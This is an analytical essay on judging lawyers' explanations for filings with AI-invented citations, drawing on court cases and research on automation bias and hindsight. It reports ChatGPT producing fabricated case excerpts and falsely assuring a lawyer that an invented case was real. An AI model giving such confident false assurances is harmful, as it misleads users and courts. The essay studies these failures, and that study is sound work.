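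The affidavit of 25 April said that the attached decisions might be incomplete and were what an unnamed "online database" had made available. The evidence to test this account came from people the lawyers did not control. The leading case was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. That court's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since its electronic filing system began in 2010, and that the docket number belonged to an unrelated case with an immigration-style caption, *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with the down arrow of its interface plainly visible.

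A month later, in *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) admitted using ChatGPT, but only to "supplement the legal research performed". The word "supplement" implied that he had done other research, which would have given him some independent reason to trust the cases. At the hearing, Castel asked what ChatGPT had been supplementing. Schwartz said he had tried Fastcase, his firm's research service, and had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases there. When Castel suggested that ChatGPT had been his research, Schwartz agreed, saying, "It became my last resort."

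The prompt history fits that admission. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled" (paused) by the defendant's bankruptcy. He then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. Castel concluded that ChatGPT was the only source of Schwartz's substantive arguments.

But the chat history also supports part of Schwartz's explanation. *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), written in defence of Schwartz and the firm, quoted the history at length. When Schwartz asked to see *Varghese*, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!" and produced what it called a brief excerpt, with a court and a citation. Someone who took ChatGPT for a search engine could well have found this convincing. The history could not show what Schwartz did outside the chat, including whether he looked for *Varghese* anywhere else, so the only evidence of that was his testimony.

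The clearest contradiction concerned a few smartphone screenshots of Schwartz's exchanges with ChatGPT, which he attached to his May affidavit. He said ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content. In the screenshots, he asks whether *Varghese* is a real case, and ChatGPT replies that it is. The screenshots were undated, and the affidavit strongly suggested that he had asked before filing something and had believed the answer.

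His second account, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, came twelve days later. In it, he said he had asked the question only after the show-cause order of 4 May, when he "highly suspected" that the case was not real, and that ChatGPT's reply had "confirmed my suspicion". If so, the reassurance came after both filings and cannot have misled him into making either. A dated prompt history attached to the first affidavit would have settled this immediately. Without one, Castel had to rely on the conflict between the two sworn statements, which he called "shifting and contradictory".

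Schwartz also said that until 4 May he could not fathom that ChatGPT might invent several cases. Castel rejected this based on the timeline. By that date Schwartz had read Avianca's reply and had understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either. He had also searched for *Varghese* himself without success and had prepared an affidavit reporting that another case could not be found.

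Each of these facts can be read innocently. Maulsby and colleagues explained that a billing error had cut off the firm's access to the federal part of Fastcase, and a failed search in a restricted database is weak evidence that a case does not exist. However, Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where anyone could look up a decision by its citation. Castel acknowledged that the testimony could mean Schwartz had failed to find *Varghese* before the March filing or only before the April one. Either way, Schwartz made a filing to the court without disclosing that he had been unable to find the case.

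Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, a court may treat someone as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Castel therefore did not have to find that Schwartz actually knew the cases were fake. Schwartz may have sincerely believed in March that software could not make up a court decision, but by late April he may have been avoiding the obvious way to find out.

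The firm never accepted the finding of bad faith. Before the ruling, Maulsby and colleagues had argued that nobody would attempt a fraud "that any lawyer would have known would be quickly uncovered". This is a good argument against deliberate invention but a much weaker one against conscious avoidance, since people often put off confirming bad news that is bound to come out. After the ruling, the firm said it would comply with the order but called its error a good-faith mistake. It had not believed that software could invent cases "out of whole cloth", according to Carrier Management (2023).

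That reply is plausible for 1 March, when few lawyers had used ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the vacation letter or the word "supplement". Castel based his findings of bad faith largely on what the lawyers did after Avianca's warning, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April. He accepted that their remorse was sincere, and fined the two lawyers and the firm $5,000 jointly.

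### Fletcher v. Experian

Unlike Castel, the Fifth Circuit had no prompt history or live testimony when it rejected a lawyer's explanation in February 2026. It tested her claims mainly by searching the sources she named. Elrod (2026) wrote the opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for a three-judge panel. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, had signed a reply brief in an appeal against sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a colleague and their firm. On 18 December 2025 the Fifth Circuit issued a show-cause order listing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. In one, the brief cited a case as reversing a sanctions award that it had actually affirmed.

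The court ordered Hersh to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", saying that some of the summaries she had used were paraphrases and differed from the official text. She did not mention AI. The court thought her explanation was not credible on its face and sent her five more questions.

The court asked when she became aware of the errors. She said she learned of them from the show-cause order, and the court saw no reason at that point to doubt her.

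The court asked Hersh which publicly available versions had misled her. She named six services, and the court went through them. Google Scholar does not provide case summaries, so it could not have supplied a faulty one. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw do, so the court read their summaries for every case cited in the brief and found none of the false quotations or propositions. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. If the quotations came from either of those, Hersh's description of her sources as "free online case repositories" was misleading.

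The court asked Hersh whether she had used AI and how she had verified her citations. She now admitted using AI, but only to "help organize and structure" her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe that this was her only use of it. She described no steps to verify the brief's factual assertions, and the court concluded that she had taken none. The court had asked her directly, and she was the one person certain to know the answer, which makes this inference from silence less likely to be unfair.

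It asked how public sources could have caused errors about the record of the case. Hersh gave no explanation. This was perhaps the most damaging of the five questions, because no defect in a case-law database could account for these errors. One of the 16 false quotations was attributed to the opposing side's brief. Hersh's brief also said that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, when the opponent had served one.

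Finally, the court asked how the paraphrased summaries had produced the false quotations. Hersh repeated that she had mistaken the summaries for the actual language of the cases, but she did not identify any of the summaries. The judges wrote that they had put "tremendous effort" into looking for them.

The court's search has a weakness because it took place about five months after Hersh filed the brief, and websites can change in that time. She could have overcome this with a single link, saved page or browser history entry, but she offered none.

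The court found by elimination that Hersh had used AI to draft a substantial portion of the brief, if not all of it, and had failed to check it. The five questions, as the order describes them, did not include a request for a prompt history or an earlier draft. A draft could have been used to test her account of the AI's role, because if the software had only rearranged her paragraphs, a version from before she used it would already have contained the false quotations. A recipient who requests drafts in the first letter may not need to search third-party websites for as long.

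The penalty was $2,500, and the court said it would probably have been more lenient had she been forthcoming.

### An earlier assurance

The Fifth Circuit also looked up what Hersh had told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas in *Powell v. Nelnet, Inc.*, a case where the misconduct did not involve AI. A client had persuaded her therapist to edit her medical records, and an earlier lawyer at the firm had handed over the altered version. Hersh inherited the case and filed two motions to block a subpoena for the therapist's communications. At a hearing in April 2025, she conceded that she had filed them without reading the court's earlier order ruling on those communications. She expressed remorse and called the case a learning experience.

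In June 2025 the magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly but imposed no fine, trusting, as Elrod recounts, that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. In a sworn declaration filed the next day, Hersh stated as the firm's managing attorney that the firm had taken measures to reinforce compliance, "including discussions regarding diligence, candor, and adherence to court rules". She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later.

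This sequence doesn't prove that the declaration was false, since the firm may well have held those discussions. But a discussion leaves almost nothing for an outsider to inspect, and it doesn't require anyone to open a cited case before filing a brief. Anyone who receives an assurance like this should ask what record each new measure will produce, and then ask to see that record for the next few documents. A promise to attach printed copies of every cited case is much easier to test than a promise to take more care.

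### Explanations that looked sound at first

An Ontario case shows the risk of accepting an explanation because it comes with an apology. Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer, filed a factum, or written argument, citing four cases. Three did not exist and the fourth contradicted her point, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* (2026). When the judge, Frederick Myers, asked whether ChatGPT had written the factum, she said no. She later wrote to him that her staff had used ChatGPT, and then told him that a law student had prepared the factum and that she had been "shocked" to find out.

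Myers accepted Lee's apology and had little apparent reason to doubt it at the time. In Sookman's (2025) account of the decision, written soon afterwards, Lee had admitted the facts, apologised and proposed steps to put things right.

Then an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers, asked her to name the staff member, and she declined. Law Times' *'Out of character'* reports that she later admitted that she had prepared the factum herself, that she had not employed an associate since 2020, and that her last law student had left the previous summer. She attributed the lies to embarrassment and shock. A disciplinary tribunal suspended her for six months in July 2026 and said it was far more troubled by the lies than by the false cases.

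Asking for a name takes one line in an email, and payroll records would have settled the matter within a day. Many of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection blamed someone else, so the request is worth making routinely. The recipient of the explanation should then hear from the named person without the speaker in the room. Lee's account of who had used ChatGPT also changed from "no" to "my staff" to "a student", which was another warning sign.

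The lawyers for Mike Lindell, chief executive of the pillow company MyPillow, offered an explanation that was harder to test. In April 2025 Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster told a federal judge in Colorado, Nina Wang, that they had filed an early draft instead of the corrected final version. They said they had not noticed until she questioned them 55 days later, as ABA Journal's *Vacation, mistaken filing led to order to show cause* reports. Such a mistake is plausible, but it would explain only how the errors reached the court, not how a draft came to contain nearly 30 defective citations. Wang wrote that neither lawyer had explained the citations "absent the use of generative artificial intelligence or gross carelessness", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned over fake citations and draft brief explanation*, and fined each of them $3,000.

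The lawyers had something close to a verification record. Above the Law's *Mike Lindell Lawyers Earn Pillow-Soft Sanction After Letting AI Do The Thinking* (2025) quotes an email from the time in which DeMaster told Kachouroff that a Westlaw report on the brief "didn't flag us for any obviously bad case law". An email written before the trouble began is much better evidence than a later recollection. This one suggests that somebody ran an automated report and was reassured by it, but it doesn't list the citations checked or provide evidence that either lawyer opened any of the cases.

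The lawyers' later conduct gave Wang another way to judge their explanation. The Gazette (2026) reports that in March 2026 she addressed further errors in the same lawyers' filings and wrote that the court could not ignore "this reoccurring conduct". Saying that the wrong draft was filed is a plea of accident, and Scott and Lyman observed that such pleas become less believable when repeated. When the errors recur, a problem with the lawyers' ordinary checking becomes the more likely cause.

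### Explanations that held up

It is hard to find an AI case in which somebody tested the whole explanation and confirmed it. Some courts have accepted explanations, as in *Gharavi v. Google*, where the lawyer blamed Bloomberg Law. But Lee's case shows that acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Rodriguez (2026) surveyed Rule 11 decisions on hallucinated filings and found that courts treat them inconsistently. Honest explanations may also be underrepresented, because a judge who believes one has less reason to publish a long decision about it.

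The closest examples come from *Mata* itself. Schwartz's defence lawyers asked Castel to follow *Braun v. Zhiguo Fu*, a 2015 decision that did not involve AI. A junior lawyer had drafted and signed a complaint wrongly stating that the plaintiff owned shares in a company. He said he had relied on others, and the documents supported him. The plaintiff had signed a statement verifying the complaint, a partner had communicated with the plaintiff, and the firm's files appeared to contain the same false information. Nothing had given the junior lawyer reason to suspect it, and the court declined to sanction him.

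LoDuca gave almost the same excuse as the lawyer in *Braun*, that he had relied on a colleague, but the record supported him less. The lawyer in *Braun* could point to several documents that he had relied on when he signed. LoDuca had only his general trust in Schwartz, and after 15 March he had a warning in his inbox.

In a smaller example, the brief that the defence lawyers filed to explain the invented cases at first listed three of them in its table of authorities, the index of cases that a brief mentions. Castel called this an innocent mistake, which the lawyers had promptly caught and corrected on their own. Anyone can confirm this from the brief. The index entries point to pages describing Schwartz's exchanges with ChatGPT and the court's orders, where the lawyers mention the cases to explain what happened and never rely on them as law.

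In *Braun* and in the corrected index, the supporting evidence already existed when the questions began, and a third party could read it without relying on the speaker's word. An honest professional who kept no drafts or notes may be unable to show that their explanation is true.

### Limits of the test

A prompt history may be missing for ordinary reasons. Users delete old chats, some services keep none, and a freelance drafter's account belongs to the freelancer. Its absence means little unless the person explaining the error deleted it after someone asked about the error. Drafts are often easier to recover, because people email them to colleagues and clients, who keep their own copies. They also allow a direct test of claims about software. The California lawyer who blamed OpenCase relied on his earliest surviving draft. That was the right kind of evidence, though anyone assessing his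 explanation would want to know whether there were earlier drafts. The New York lawyer who blamed malware said he had compared two versions of his document twelve days apart. Someone else could repeat that comparison, ideally with copies from a backup or a colleague's mailbox.

Honest people also misremember. Schwartz said in his declaration that LoDuca had come into his office to sign the April affidavit. At the hearing, two days after filing the declaration, Schwartz said he had carried the affidavit to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away. Castel recorded the conflict in a footnote but did not list it among his grounds for finding bad faith. The affidavit's notary section also gave the month as January instead of April, which the defence called a clerical error. Castel had specifically asked about the notarisation but did not base any finding of bad faith on it.

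He was right to give such slips little weight. Neither version of the walk down the corridor helped Schwartz, whereas the word "supplement" made his research look better than it was. A change in the story deserves more suspicion when it favours the speaker, concerns something the speaker would probably remember, and follows the discovery of new evidence. Schwartz also testified that he thought "F.3d" in a citation meant "federal district, third department". Moments later he agreed that it stands for the third series of the Federal Reporter. Castel did not believe that a litigator of some thirty years had been confused about it.

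Some questions depend entirely on memory. ChatGPT's homepage warned that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", and Maulsby and colleagues understood that first-time users saw further warnings. They said Schwartz did not remember seeing these, and suggested that the warnings had probably not reappeared because he had already tried the program once or twice with his children. No document in the case could confirm or refute that.

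"Did you use AI?" has become a poor question because generative features are now built into software that people have used for years. Casetext, for example, was known as a legal research service, and its technology is now part of an AI assistant called CoCounsel. A lawyer who answers "no, just a legal database" may sincerely believe it, as the Louisiana lawyer apparently did about Westlaw Precision. Better questions are which products the person opened, which features they used, and whether any text in the final document came from those features. False answers to these questions are also harder to excuse as misunderstandings.

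The opposite mistake is to infer AI use where there was none. In March 2026 Myers, the judge Lee had misled, considered a factum by another lawyer, Khalid Parvaiz, that cited real cases correctly but quoted passages that did not appear in them. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc*, Myers (2026) wrote that this "may involve the next generation of AI hallucinations". Parvaiz denied using AI and said he had carelessly misread the cases. According to Law Times' *Judge refers case to LSO after lawyer files factum*, Parvaiz admitted to five paragraphs with inaccurate quotations, but Myers found seven and could find nothing in the cited decisions similar to any of the quotations. Myers referred the matter to the Law Society.

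The mismatch is strong evidence against misreading, because someone who misreads a judgment usually produces a distorted version of something in it. It is weaker evidence that Parvaiz used AI, because he might have turned his own notes into quotations, copied the quotations from another document or made them up. Lawyers misquoted cases long before chatbots existed, and a denial of AI use looks the same whether or not it is honest.

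How much proof the recipient needs depends on what they plan to do with the finding. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found clear and convincing evidence that a former government lawyer had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. The quotations came from an AI tool whose output he had failed to verify. The court publicly reprimanded him, also citing his lack of candour. A finding that someone lied about using AI can end a career, so it calls for evidence of that strength. An employer who only wants to add a citation check needs much less, and can record that the quotations are not in the cited cases, that nobody checked them against those cases before filing, and that their origin remains unknown.

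## Finding the check that failed

To prevent an error from happening again, an employer has to know which check was missing. Even the person who made the error may not know.

### Why a sincere explanation can name the wrong cause

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked directly. A study of 378 people choosing between four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right-hand side that nobody mentioned.

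People can also blame something that had no effect. In another of the studies, 90 students watched a short documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Many lawyers could likewise be blaming real problems that made little difference to whether they caught the errors.

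Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking. In one study, readers of a passage from a novel said certain paragraphs had added to its emotional impact, though removing those paragraphs made no difference. Students who had read the version without them predicted almost exactly the effect those readers reported. So if a lawyer believes "I was rushed" and a judge finds it convincing, the judge's agreement adds little evidence, because both may be relying on the same general idea of what rushing does to people.

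The studies have limits. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also think people are often right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. For example, a lawyer who was in hospital on the filing date can probably say why nobody checked the brief. Other psychologists have since disputed how widely the general conclusion applies.

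People can remember what happened without knowing how it influenced them, so "Did you open this case, and where?" is likely to get a more reliable answer than "Why didn't you catch this?" In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which on average doubled how often they later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

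The shoppers had nothing at stake, unlike a professional facing a penalty. Self-serving attribution is the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame circumstances for failures. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the psychological research, distinguishes such motives from mental processes that people cannot observe in themselves even when they want to, but both can affect the same explanation. Self-serving attribution would lead a professional to blame someone or something else, such as a paralegal or software. Most of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection did deny writing the false text, though honest people who delegate their drafting would say the same.

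Hindsight is a further source of distortion, for the person investigating as well as the person explaining. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were also told which of four possible outcomes had occurred, although three of the four were false. Students who weren't told an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across 24 such comparisons, naming an outcome always made it seem more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, students asked to answer as if they had not been told the outcome could not fully do so.

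Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed important. Students who were told the British had won gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats than did students who were told the Gurkhas had won. An odd docket number can likewise look like an obvious warning to someone who already knows the case is invented. The professional may sincerely say "I should have seen it", and the investigator may agree, even though the citation did not stand out among thirty others at the time.

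The evidence for hindsight bias is extensive but mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's results. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome they were told about, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable than before. An investigator should guard against hindsight bias without assuming that it has distorted every account.

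### Acting on false output and missing what the machine did not flag

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report for NASA. A person makes a commission error by following a machine's advice without verifying it or despite evidence against it, and an omission error by missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A lawyer who files a brief citing a case that ChatGPT invented has made a commission error. A lawyer who leaves a misquotation in a brief after citation-checking software shows no warnings has made an omission error. Mike Lindell's lawyers may have made this second kind of error after a Westlaw report reassured them. Omission errors are harder to prevent than commission errors, because someone has to check where the machine reported nothing wrong as well as what it produced.

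Skitka measured both errors in 80 students using a simple flight simulation. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

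Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is evidently not enough to make people check it, which makes Deloitte's statement that its staff had received training in the limits of AI less reassuring.

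The aid also helped students respond correctly to more events, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for students without it. An office that bans AI after an embarrassing error may make more errors overall, though more familiar ones.

Reading judgments takes lawyers far more effort than glancing at gauges takes students, which probably makes the problem worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to a machine when its output is harder to verify. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

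### Does accountability make people check?

A signature on a court filing is supposed to make the signer careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this idea in 2000. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that participants in their flight simulation who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and did better on the task as a whole. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students had to identify enemies in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless the researchers held them accountable.

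The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline-type "glass cockpit" pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt more accountable did perform better, but the researchers made that comparison only afterwards, and it can't show that the feeling caused the better performance. Perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable. The experiment may have had no significant effect because professionals already feel so accountable that an experiment can add little.

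Lawyers resemble the pilots more than the students, since every lawyer who files a false citation is already accountable for it. But few lawyers expect anyone to ask how they checked a brief, whereas the participants in the 2000 experiment had to justify how they worked. Having a partner routinely ask "How did you check these citations?" before filing would be closer to that experiment than giving another reminder about the signature. Nobody seems to have tested this with lawyers.

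### Professionals given faulty advice

Several recent trials have given doctors AI advice that was sometimes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

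Doctors who received sound advice in all six cases scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice in three of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had sound advice in the other three cases, so the harm in the cases with flawed advice was probably greater than these averages suggest. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that a training course isn't enough to prevent the errors people explain by saying "I didn't know".

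Professionals can also look at the evidence and still be misled. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer questions alone and then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the system's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

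On 48 occasions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. When doctors thought that none of the sources supported the system's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign whether doctors thought the sources supported the system. A doctor who was already half persuaded may have read the source more generously. But these doctors had made some kind of check, so a doctor can truthfully say "I looked at the source" even when the check failed.

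Other trials found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. In 5,264 AI-assisted observations, the AI's prediction was wrong 120 times, and the pathologists clearly adopted its error 12 times. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. An office choosing between tools needs both figures. The first depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong, while the second comes closer to measuring how well people catch its errors.

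"There was no time" is among the most believable excuses, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, sometimes under time pressure. In 560 assessments made with AI support, wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgment 38 times, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. That rate of about 7% was similar with and without time pressure, though the experts' estimates seemed to be further off when they were rushed. The researchers used only descriptive statistics for this comparison, so it is only suggestive. The experts also did look at the samples, and a deadline may matter more when it leads someone to skip the check entirely.

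Seniority offers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A senior person's approval of a junior's AI-assisted draft therefore provides some assurance, but much less than the senior person's usual accuracy would suggest.

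*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* describes a similar initial run of correct output in legal drafting. In its simplified mathematical model, a chatbot writing a brief produces sound legal analysis and then an invented case. A lawyer who checks the first few paragraphs and finds them accurate may relax just before the false citation appears. It is uncertain whether real systems fail in this order, but checking only the opening pages is risky either way.

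### From the explanation to the check

Most excuses imply that some check should have caught the error. For example, if a lawyer says that a colleague wrote the brief, somebody should have looked up the colleague's citations. The investigator can name that check and then find out whether nobody had set it up, somebody skipped it, or somebody did it but it could not have caught this kind of error.

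| Explanation | Check that should have caught the error | Evidence to seek | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted colleague wrote it | Either the writer or the signer opens every source | The instructions to the colleague; the colleague's own account and search history | Name one checker for each document; the writer hands over a copy of every source |
| I read it for style | Somebody compares the text with its sources | Tracked changes and comments, to see whether any concern the content of a source | Make source checking a separate task from proofreading |
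| I verified it in another AI tool | The tool retrieves the original document | The tool's history, to see whether it opened a document or only wrote an answer | Require the checker to open the original |
| I did not know the software contained AI | The office reviews new software and tells staff which features generate text | Purchase records, settings, staff notices and on-screen warnings | List approved features; require source checks whatever the software |
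| There was no time | Somebody reserves time for checking | Dates on drafts; checking in documents from quiet weeks | Set an earlier internal deadline; cut any citation nobody has checked |
| A draft was released by mistake | Whoever releases the document confirms that it is the checked version | Upload logs; a corrected version dated before the release | Block release unless a verification record is attached |
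| I looked at the source and it seemed to fit | The checker compares the exact claim with the exact passage | The passage the checker relied on | Have the checker mark the passage and summarise it before rereading the claim |
| Editing software changed the text | Somebody checks the final version after the last automatic edit | A comparison of the versions before and after the edit | Allow no automatic edits after the source check |

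The row on time needs the most care, because the evidence must come from other documents. The film experiment needed a group of students who watched without the noise to show that the noise was harmless. An investigator can make a rough version of that comparison by checking ten filings from weeks with no urgent deadline for signs that someone opened the cited cases. If those filings show no more checking than the rushed one, an earlier deadline won't help. If the lawyer printed every case except this time, the explanation becomes much more credible.

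When someone blames a colleague for missing an error, it often turns out that each thought the other was checking. The person who wrote a legal filing may have expected the signer to look up the cases, while the signer trusted the writer's experience. Both may be telling the truth, and asking them separately what they thought the other would do can reveal the misunderstanding.

Evidence of a check made with another tool is easy to lose. The Louisiana lawyer who said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision could not give the court the research history. According to 404 Media, she testified that she couldn't provide it because the lawyer who produced the citations had since been suspended from practice. An office that keeps research histories in its own accounts would still have them after a lawyer leaves.

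When someone says the wrong draft went out, the investigator should ask to see the right one. Judge Wingate and Lindell's lawyers both gave explanations of this kind. If a corrected version existed before the release, the release step failed. If nobody had produced one, the office had not yet checked the document, and a better upload procedure would only have delayed the error.

More than one row usually applies. Checking the final text against its sources is a good place to start, because it can catch a false citation whether it came from a paralegal, a chatbot or an editing program. But this check is the last task before a deadline, so it is the most likely to be skipped, and an office that relies on it has to reserve time for it.

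### If excuses are strategic

A sceptic may object that people facing a penalty say whatever will reduce it, often with a lawyer's help. Their explanations would then show only what they think the judge will accept, not what went wrong. Jisuh Lee's invented law student supports this view, because anyone who had redesigned student supervision in response would have repaired a check unrelated to the error.

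But speakers also say things that hurt them. The Florida lawyer who blamed a paralegal admitted that he had not reviewed the authorities in the draft. The Washington DC lawyer who blamed editing software told the court, as quoted by 404 Media, that he "failed to heed the warning" from his research product and had not double-checked the citations. By mentioning the warning, he gave up the excuse that he didn't know the product might be wrong. Because these admissions go against the speaker's interest, they are better evidence than the excuses they accompany, and both identify the missing check.

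Admissions can be strategic too. Lawyers usually face lighter penalties for carelessness than for dishonesty, so someone suspected of knowingly citing false cases has good reason to confess to haste. The investigator should ask what accusation the speaker was trying to avoid. The Washington lawyer's admission still looks credible by this test, because admitting that he ignored an explicit warning makes his conduct look more reckless.

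Records can confirm the facts in an excuse without confirming that those facts caused the error. The Texas lawyer who blamed computer trouble gave the court a $480 invoice for repairs to his office's email, monitors and printer. The invoice is good evidence that the computers were faulty. But he also said he had read his law clerk's draft without thoroughly examining the cases in it, and nothing on the invoice explains why.

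Often no one can tell whether the person would have checked without the deadline, illness or computer fault. Other documents by the same person can make one answer more likely, but there may be too few of them, and offices rarely keep records of routine checks. An office can sometimes fix the problem without knowing the answer. If all the evidence indicates that nobody opened the sources, requiring someone to open them and keep copies will help whether the cause was haste, habit or misplaced trust, though it won't stop someone who is prepared to fake the copies.

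### Why "human error" is a poor place to stop

Judges Neals and Wingate blamed human error and a lapse in oversight, which could describe almost any failed check. Investigators who stop at that explanation can recommend only that the person take more care, get more training or leave.

Replacing the person who missed the error often achieves little. By Cummings's count, 39 of the 40 students with the automated aid in Skitka's flight simulation followed at least one wrong instruction, so almost any substitute from the same group would have done the same. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looks for the causes of automation bias in the technical design and the organisation as well as in the user.

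Cummings gives a military example of how a display's design can contribute to an error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian passenger plane, killing everyone on board. They believed the plane was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing. The display did not show how fast the plane's altitude was changing, so the crew had to calculate it during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. The explanation "the crew misjudged the altitude" is accurate, but it leaves out the display and so gives nobody a reason to change it.

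An AI drafting tool can create a similar problem on a much smaller scale. A citation it copied from a database may look exactly like one it made up, and the reader has to work out which is which. Linking each citation to the full judgment would make checking quicker, although Chanda's results show that a link can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Links also help only if the organisation makes someone responsible for opening them.

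The individual may well be the main problem, as when a lawyer ignores repeated warnings or invents a law student. One way to tell is to ask whether competent colleagues, with the same tool, instructions and time, would have caught the error. If most of them would have, the inquiry should concentrate on the person, and otherwise on the tool and the procedure. The colleagues should see the draft before anyone tells them which citation was false, because Fischhoff's students could not set aside an outcome they already knew.

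## Allowing for how observers assign blame

Professionals who have to explain an error usually have some idea which answers will attract more blame. Experiments on how observers judge accidents show roughly the incentives this creates. They measure listeners' judgments, so they don't prove that any speaker has slanted their account. But if people judge the same mistake much more harshly once they hear a particular detail, the recipient of an explanation should expect some speakers to leave that detail out.

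### The moral crumple zone

Observers can also blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a human operator took the blame for an automated system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology.

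Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had for weeks put up with the clogged pipe that started it, and somebody else had designed the control room.

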